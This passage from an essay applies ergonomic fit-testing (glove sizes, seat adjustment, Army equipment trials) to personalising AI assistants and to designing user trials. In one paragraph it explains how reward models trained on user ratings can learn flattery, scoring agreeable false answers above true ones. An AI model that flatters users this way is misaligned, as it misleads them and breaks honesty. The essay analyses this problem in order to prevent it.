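Each policy can still be tested separately with boundary cases. HFES tests each glove size on people at the edges of its intended range, people scattered inside it and some outside it. Choi and colleagues recommend developing the middle size first, then its neighbours one at a time, and checking for gaps and overlaps after each. A developer could likewise find the range of users that each policy serves, then look for people outside all of those ranges.

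A continuous control can preserve the original guarantee. Let g(u, s) be the amount by which the policy at setting s falls short of user u's requirement, so the user passes if g is zero or less. Suppose user u passes at setting s, and user v passes at setting r. If g is jointly convex in user and setting, then for any t between 0 and 1,

g(t × u + (1 − t) × v, t × s + (1 − t) × r) ≤ t × g(u, s) + (1 − t) × g(v, r) ≤ 0.

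In some cases, a user whose preferences are a mixture of two other users' preferences will be satisfied by the same mixture of their settings. This is true of answer length if everyone accepts anything within 50 words of their ideal. A control that serves people who want 100 words and 300 words, and can stop anywhere between, also serves someone who wants 200.

But a smooth control isn't always enough. The three policies described earlier scored 8 for detail and 2 for caution, 2 and 8, and 6 on both. If a slider blends only the first two, its midpoint scores 5 on both. Users who care only about detail or only about caution have no regret at their preferred end. Someone who weighs the two equally gets 5 at every setting but would get 6 from the third policy, a regret of 1. Under a cap of 0.5, both extreme users pass and this one fails. The condition fails because the user's weights multiply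 the policy's scores, and that product isn't jointly convex. A developer who caps regret should therefore test users from the middle even when the control is continuous.

### The costs of letting behaviour vary

Settings help only the people who use them. In the ten-dimension example, the accommodated fraction rises from 35% to 59% if everyone who would benefit changes their settings, but only to 41% if a quarter of them do. The default therefore matters almost as much as a fixed policy would. There is also a case for setting it to suit the people least likely to find the controls, since the others can adjust the settings themselves.

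Some methods of personalisation require much more information about users than others. A choice among six presets gives the developer at most 2.6 bits of information, whereas a profile based on months of conversation could reveal a user's health, religion and politics. Even a preset can be sensitive, because choosing plain text for a screen reader suggests a disability. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by asking for the preference ("no tables") instead of the reason for it, and by letting users see and delete what the assistant has stored.

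Flattery is a more serious problem, because it can look like good service. Suppose a user rates answers 10 points higher when they agree with the user's opinion and 5 points higher when they are accurate. When the user is wrong, a reward model fitted to these ratings scores a false answer that agrees with the user 5 points above a true one that doesn't. Training on pooled comparisons can also produce flattery, since prompts often reveal what the user believes, but a personal reward model learns how much flattery each user rewards. A developer can prevent this by requiring the same minimum accuracy at every setting and letting users adjust only how the assistant presents the facts.

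Separate policies can also divide people into groups that get different answers. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly to avoid echo chambers. With only six policies, outsiders can ask all six the same question and compare the answers, which they can't do when every user has a different policy. But six policies could still produce six accounts of the same election. Differences in length or tone are fairly harmless, but if the assistant mentions different facts to different users, they could be unable to argue from common ground.

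Some limits have to hold at every setting. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. Removing them would exclude some extreme views, but it could also exclude a reward model that represents people with an unusual but legitimate need, such as answers without tables. A preference can be rare without being harmful, so the developer should define the limits by the harm they prevent, as the bans on helping to build weapons do.

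The developer then has to check that the limits hold. Testers can examine each of six policies thoroughly, but ten controls with three positions each have 59,049 combinations, and testers can try only a sample of them. A safeguard that works with each control separately may fail when a user combines, say, the briefest answers with the boldest tone. A developer who can't rule out such failures has a reason to offer fewer controls, even if that accommodates fewer people.

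## Checking the result with real people

An accommodated fraction calculated from body measurements predicts how many people a seat or glove will fit before they have tried it. Ergonomists have reason to distrust this prediction because boundary cases often cover fewer people than planned, fabric bunches when the wearer bends, and two people of the same size can sit differently. In *Product Fit and Sizing*, Robinette, Veitch and colleagues (2025) argue that clothes and equipment still fit badly, after hundreds of years of body measurement and decades of 3D scanning, because hardly anyone records what happens when people try the products on.

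### Fit mapping

In fit mapping, a tester measures a varied group of people and has each of them try on the real product in every size that might suit them. Each person moves as they would when using the product, and the tester records whether each size fits and, if it doesn't, what is wrong. The tester then plots these results against the body measurements to find the range of bodies that each size fits. A larger survey of body measurements gives the share of the population within those ranges. Hong and Choi's glove study followed this pattern.

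The map also shows what kind of fix a product needs. Robinette and colleagues describe interviews in which people from the fashion industry agreed that sizing was failing but disagreed about how to fix it, because none of them had evidence of the cause. The maker needs another size if there is a gap between sizes, and could drop one if two sizes fit the same people.

Simulation would be cheaper, but Robinette and Veitch (2016), in *Sustainable Sizing*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that virtual fitting with simulated people and products was "not yet effective". They thought it could improve if developers added fit-mapping data to the models. Both have long worked as fit consultants, so they aren't neutral, and software may have improved in the ten years since their review.

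A physical test can provide a lot of detail about fit. *Compatibility of Army Systems with Anthropometric Characteristics of Female Soldiers* (Todd, Paquette and Bensel, 1997) reports a US Army trial in which 203 women tried 11 items of clothing and equipment, most of it designed around men. Eight of the items fitted unacceptably on more than 15% of the women.

| Item | Unacceptable fit | Main problems |
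|---|---|---|
| Cold-weather mittens | 96.1% | Too long; hard to bend the trigger finger or make a fist |
| Vehicle crew's coverall | 88.5% | Back too wide and long; legs too long |
| Mechanics' coverall | 71.7% | Torso too wide; legs too long |
| Large pack with frame | 61.5% | Torso too long; clashes with both vests |
| Armour vest | 43.1% | Torso too long; no room for the bust |
| Load-carrying vest | 29.0% | Torso too long; clashes with pack and armour |
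| Cold-weather parka | 26.5% | Sleeves and waist too long |
| Wet-weather trousers | 15.5% | Loose; hinder marching, climbing and squatting |

These failure rates cover only the items tested and women up to 5 feet 5 inches tall, who make up about 65% of women in the Army. If the mittens had fitted every taller woman, they would still have failed about 62% of all women, but the trousers might have failed only 10%. Before the trial, Todd and colleagues dropped items if soldiers and project officers agreed that they fitted or a computer simulation predicted few problems, so the trial can't show how often that simulation was wrong.

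The pack and the two vests also interfered with one another, which a test of each item alone would miss. An assistant's habits can interfere in the same way. A user may be happy with a safety notice, a list of sources and a summary when each appears alone, but be unable to find the answer when all three surround it.

### Drivers of the same size

Simulations of vehicle interiors have been more reliable than simulations of clothes, mainly because researchers built the vehicle simulations from measurements of how real people sit. Those measurements also show that body size determines little about how a person sits.

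Garneau and Parkinson (2007), in *Including Preference in Anthropometry-Driven Models for Design*, asked 42 male students to pedal an exercise cycle and set the seat where they liked it. The best straight-line prediction was

seat height = 0.515 × height + 22.1 mm.

The students' height explained 41% of the variance in the seat height they chose. Their choices typically differed from the prediction by 35 mm. The researchers call the remaining variation "preference", although it also includes differences in leg length among men of the same height.

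They then compared five methods of choosing an adjustment range for 95% of male soldiers. To score the methods, they simulated 1,000 men, giving each a seat height from the formula plus random variation of the size they had measured.

| Basis for the range | Range | Simulated men served |
|---|---|---|
| Hip height, estimated as a fixed share of body height | 139 mm | 82.5% |
| Hip height, measured directly | 187 mm | 93.2% |
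| The students' chosen seat heights | 181 mm | 93.6% |
| Average choice predicted from height | 135 mm | 82.5% |
| Predicted choice plus individual variation | 192 mm | 95.0% |

The fourth method uses data from real riders and still leaves out 17.5% of men. It predicts seat heights for a short man and a tall man whose heights differ by 262 mm, which gives a range of 0.515 × 262 = 135 mm. But some short men want a lower seat than the formula predicts, and some tall men want a higher one. The last method scores exactly 95% because it uses the same simulated men as the test. Measured hip height also did well, which Garneau and Parkinson attribute to the problem being simple, with only one dimension.

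Truck drivers' seat positions also vary for reasons other than body size. Reed (2005), in *Development of a New Eyellipse and Seating Accommodation Model for Trucks*, measured 63 people in an adjustable cab. After he allowed for body size and steering wheel position, how far back drivers sat still had a standard deviation of 37.7 mm. He estimates that the total standard deviation for American men, with the wheel in a fixed position, is 49.3 mm. Body size therefore leaves 58% of the variance (37.7² / 49.3²) unexplained. Body measurements barely improved the prediction of seat height.

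If body size explains a share s of the variance and everything is normally distributed, a range that a designer expects to suit 95% of people actually suits

2Φ(1.96 × √s) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s at 0.42, that is about 80%. Leaving out preference can also make a designer overestimate how much adjustment people need, though Garneau and Parkinson consider underestimates more common.

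A model can predict the average driver's position accurately and still be wrong about most individuals. *A Statistical Method for Predicting Automobile Driving Posture* (Reed, Manary and colleagues, 2002) describes a model built from data on 68 people in a laboratory and tested on 120 people who had driven five real cars. In every car, the model predicted the average front-to-back position of drivers' eyes to within 9 mm, but individual drivers' eye positions varied around their predicted positions with a standard deviation of 48 mm.

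This matters more when a design has less room. Parkinson and Reed (2006) say in *Optimizing Vehicle Occupant Packaging* that standard methods work well when a design has few constraints, but that a cab with little headroom and restricted sightlines needs a model that includes the variation between individuals. The National Academies' *Assessing Lifecycle and Human Costs of Bus Operator Workstation Design and Components* (2024) illustrates such a model with four truck drivers. For each driver, the researchers simulated about 100 people of the same size and shape but with different preferences. A cab suited 97% of one group and only 54% of another. Simulating a single person of each size would have given a yes or no instead of the probability that someone of that size will fit.

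### Reward models and simulated users

AI developers also use substitutes for people, such as reward models and language models that play users with a given age, country or set of opinions. Kim et al. and Srewa et al., for example, tested their methods only on substitutes.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons for caution about using reward models or simulated users in place of real people. In *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models often picked the wrong answer for a particular user. Simulated users can be too predictable. Lee and colleagues' method predicted simulated users' choices far more accurately than those of the real participants in PRISM. Real people may have weaker tastes or choose less consistently than the characters researchers invent.

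For groups, the main danger is too little variation, which *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found in models' moral judgments. A language model told to answer as a 60-year-old Brazilian woman may give the typical answer for that description every time, much as the fourth method for the cycle seat gave every man of the same height the same seat.

Suppose the answer lengths that members of a group want have a standard deviation of 1, and each person accepts anything within 1.5 of their ideal. An assistant whose answer length is set to the group's average serves 87% of them. If a simulation of the group has a standard deviation of only 0.6, it predicts 99%. The developer would expect to leave out one person in 100 instead of one in eight, and would see little reason to offer a length setting.

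To address this, the developer can follow the cycle study's example by asking a few hundred real people the same questions as the simulated users, on two occasions, and checking whether the simulated users differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Making the language model's output more random wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make each simulated user inconsistent, whereas real users differ from one another in lasting ways. Even without the check, simulated users are useful for finding obvious faults, since they can try thousands of phrasings overnight.

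### Why the judges must be new people

Training adds another problem, because it searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some answers score highly by mistake. Suppose the true quality of possible answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of quality. If a developer generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score, its score will be about 3.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above. The gap widens as the developer generates more answers, and with 10,000 the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7.

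A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may repeat the first one's mistakes. The people who made those comparisons are also poor judges of the resulting policy. If they like a confident tone more than most users do, the reward model will have learned to score confidence too highly, and they will approve of the policy trained with it.

The final test therefore needs people whose choices weren't used to train the reward model or the policy. Holding back some of each person's comparisons isn't enough, because training on the rest still fits the model to that person's tastes. The test group also shouldn't have been used to choose between candidate policies, because the highest score is partly luck. If 20 policies each serve 80% of users and the developer tests each one on a different sample of 200 people, the best result will typically be about 85%.

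### A trial with users

The trial below adapts ergonomic practice to an AI assistant. Its ergonomic parts come largely from *Abridged Procedural Guide to Aircrew Anthropometric Accommodation Assessment* (Price, 1993), a Navy guide to testing cockpits. The numbers for the assistant are illustrative.

Price's minimum is four people: short and thin, short and heavy, tall and thin, and tall and heavy. If there is room for more, he adds another small person and another large one, then one or two from the middle of the range. A developer can test far more people and needs two separate groups. The first is a random sample of 400 from the target population, which estimates the accommodated fraction to within about 3 percentage points if the true figure is 90%. The second is 80 other users, ten near each of eight boundary points, whose results show how the policy fails. These results should be left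 out of the overall fraction because they would heavily overrepresent people with unusual tastes.

Before anyone sees a result, the developer has to set the acceptance rule, including the minimum rating, the cap on regret and the tasks on which no failure is allowed. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to lower the pass mark until the policy passes. Price recommends taking measurements first and setting requirements later, because testers who know the minimum are more likely to alter or select data to meet it. The developer can address both concerns by having one team write and seal the rule while another runs the sessions without knowing it. The second team should record measurements as well as passes and failures. Price's testers note by how many inches a pilot misses a control, so they can reuse the data if the requirement changes. For an assistant, the measurements might be ratings,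 minutes spent and the number of times someone had to rephrase a question.

Test conditions should be realistic. Price prefers to test with actual aircrew in full flight gear, because aircrew know how people really sit and which controls they use together. People testing an assistant should likewise ask their own questions, in their own language and on their own devices. The developer can add a few common tasks with a checkable result, such as finding the dose on a medicine label.

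Price also warns that reluctant subjects may barely stretch for a button and that eager ones may stretch further than they normally would. Similarly, a paid tester may rephrase a question five times when an ordinary user would give up after two. Paying participants the same amount however much they use the assistant removes some of the pressure to keep trying.

The trial should last for weeks, because first impressions can mislead. The car drivers settled into their seats during a 15-minute drive, and their eyes were on average 9 mm lower by the end. Reed found that truck drivers on a test track sat 2.5 degrees more upright than people in the laboratory cab, which put their eyes 28 mm further forward. Garneau and Parkinson suspect that a seat height chosen after a few turns of the pedals would be wrong for a long ride. Asking someone to choose between two answers is a similarly brief test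 of an assistant they may use every day.

The developer needs to account for participants who leave early. If 300 of the 400 finish the trial and 270 of those meet every requirement, the developer could report 90%. But the true figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 67.5%, if nobody who left was well served, to 92.5%, if everyone who left was. The developer can narrow that range only by contacting the people who left.

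When a participant rejects an answer or stops using the assistant, the developer should record why, since different complaints need different remedies. Todd and colleagues suggested smaller sizes for the mittens and shorter sleeves for the parka. In a separate test of vehicles, 63% of women couldn't easily reach the fuel valves on a tanker truck, and the suggested solution was to use the ladder already provided. Similarly, some of an assistant's users may need to learn about an existing setting.

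Finally, the developer should publish the fraction of participants the policy served beside the predicted fraction, and compare the prediction with the result for each person. The predictions might, for example, be based on each participant's stated preferences.

| | Served in the trial | Not served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be served | 312 | 48 | 360 |
| Predicted not to be served | 24 | 16 | 40 |
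| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The policy served 84% of people, below the predicted 90%. The 48 people it unexpectedly failed are the most useful to interview, because they probably have needs that the preference model left out. Matching fractions wouldn't prove the predictions right. If the policy had unexpectedly failed 24 people and unexpectedly served 24 others, it would have served 90% as predicted, but the predictions would still have been wrong about 48 people.

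### Adapting to a poor fit

People adapt to designs that don't suit them, as many T-38 pilots did. A driver who wants to sit beyond the end of the seat's travel moves the seat as far as it goes. According to the National Academies, such drivers can often get moderately comfortable by adjusting the rest of their body.

When a driver wants to sit beyond the seat's range of adjustment, the recorded position shows the seat's limit rather than the driver's preference. Statisticians call such data censored. When Reed compared his model with 24 drivers in six real trucks, censoring was extensive in four of the trucks. A designer who based the next truck on those drivers' seat positions would build in the same limits.

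An assistant's usage records can mislead in the same way. If the assistant never writes fewer than 150 words, its records can't show which users would choose 50, and a reward model trained on its answers learns little about those users. Vehicle researchers avoid this problem by testing people in prototypes that adjust further than any product would. A developer can do the same by including answers in the trial that are much shorter, blunter or more cautious than those the assistant normally gives.

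People may also come to prefer what they are used to. To measure this, a developer can randomly assign half the participants to policy A and half to policy B for a month, then let everyone try both and ask which they would keep. Suppose 70% of those who started with A choose A, as do 40% of those who started with B. If familiarity helps both policies equally, A's underlying support is halfway between, at 55%, and familiarity moves it 15 points in either direction. A developer who asked only current users of A would report 70% support for it.

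Whether a user who has adapted to the assistant counts as served is debatable. Learning to write a clearer question takes little effort, and a user who has grown to like brief answers has no complaint. But users may also stop asking for things they no longer expect to get, and their ratings can then rise even though the assistant hasn't improved. A reasonable rule is to accept adaptation in matters of taste if it takes little effort, and to judge essential requirements by results. A pilot who can reach the throttle only with a loose harness still fails the test, even if the pilot is used to flying that way. By the same rule, an assistant fails a user who has learned to check every dose it gives against the packet.
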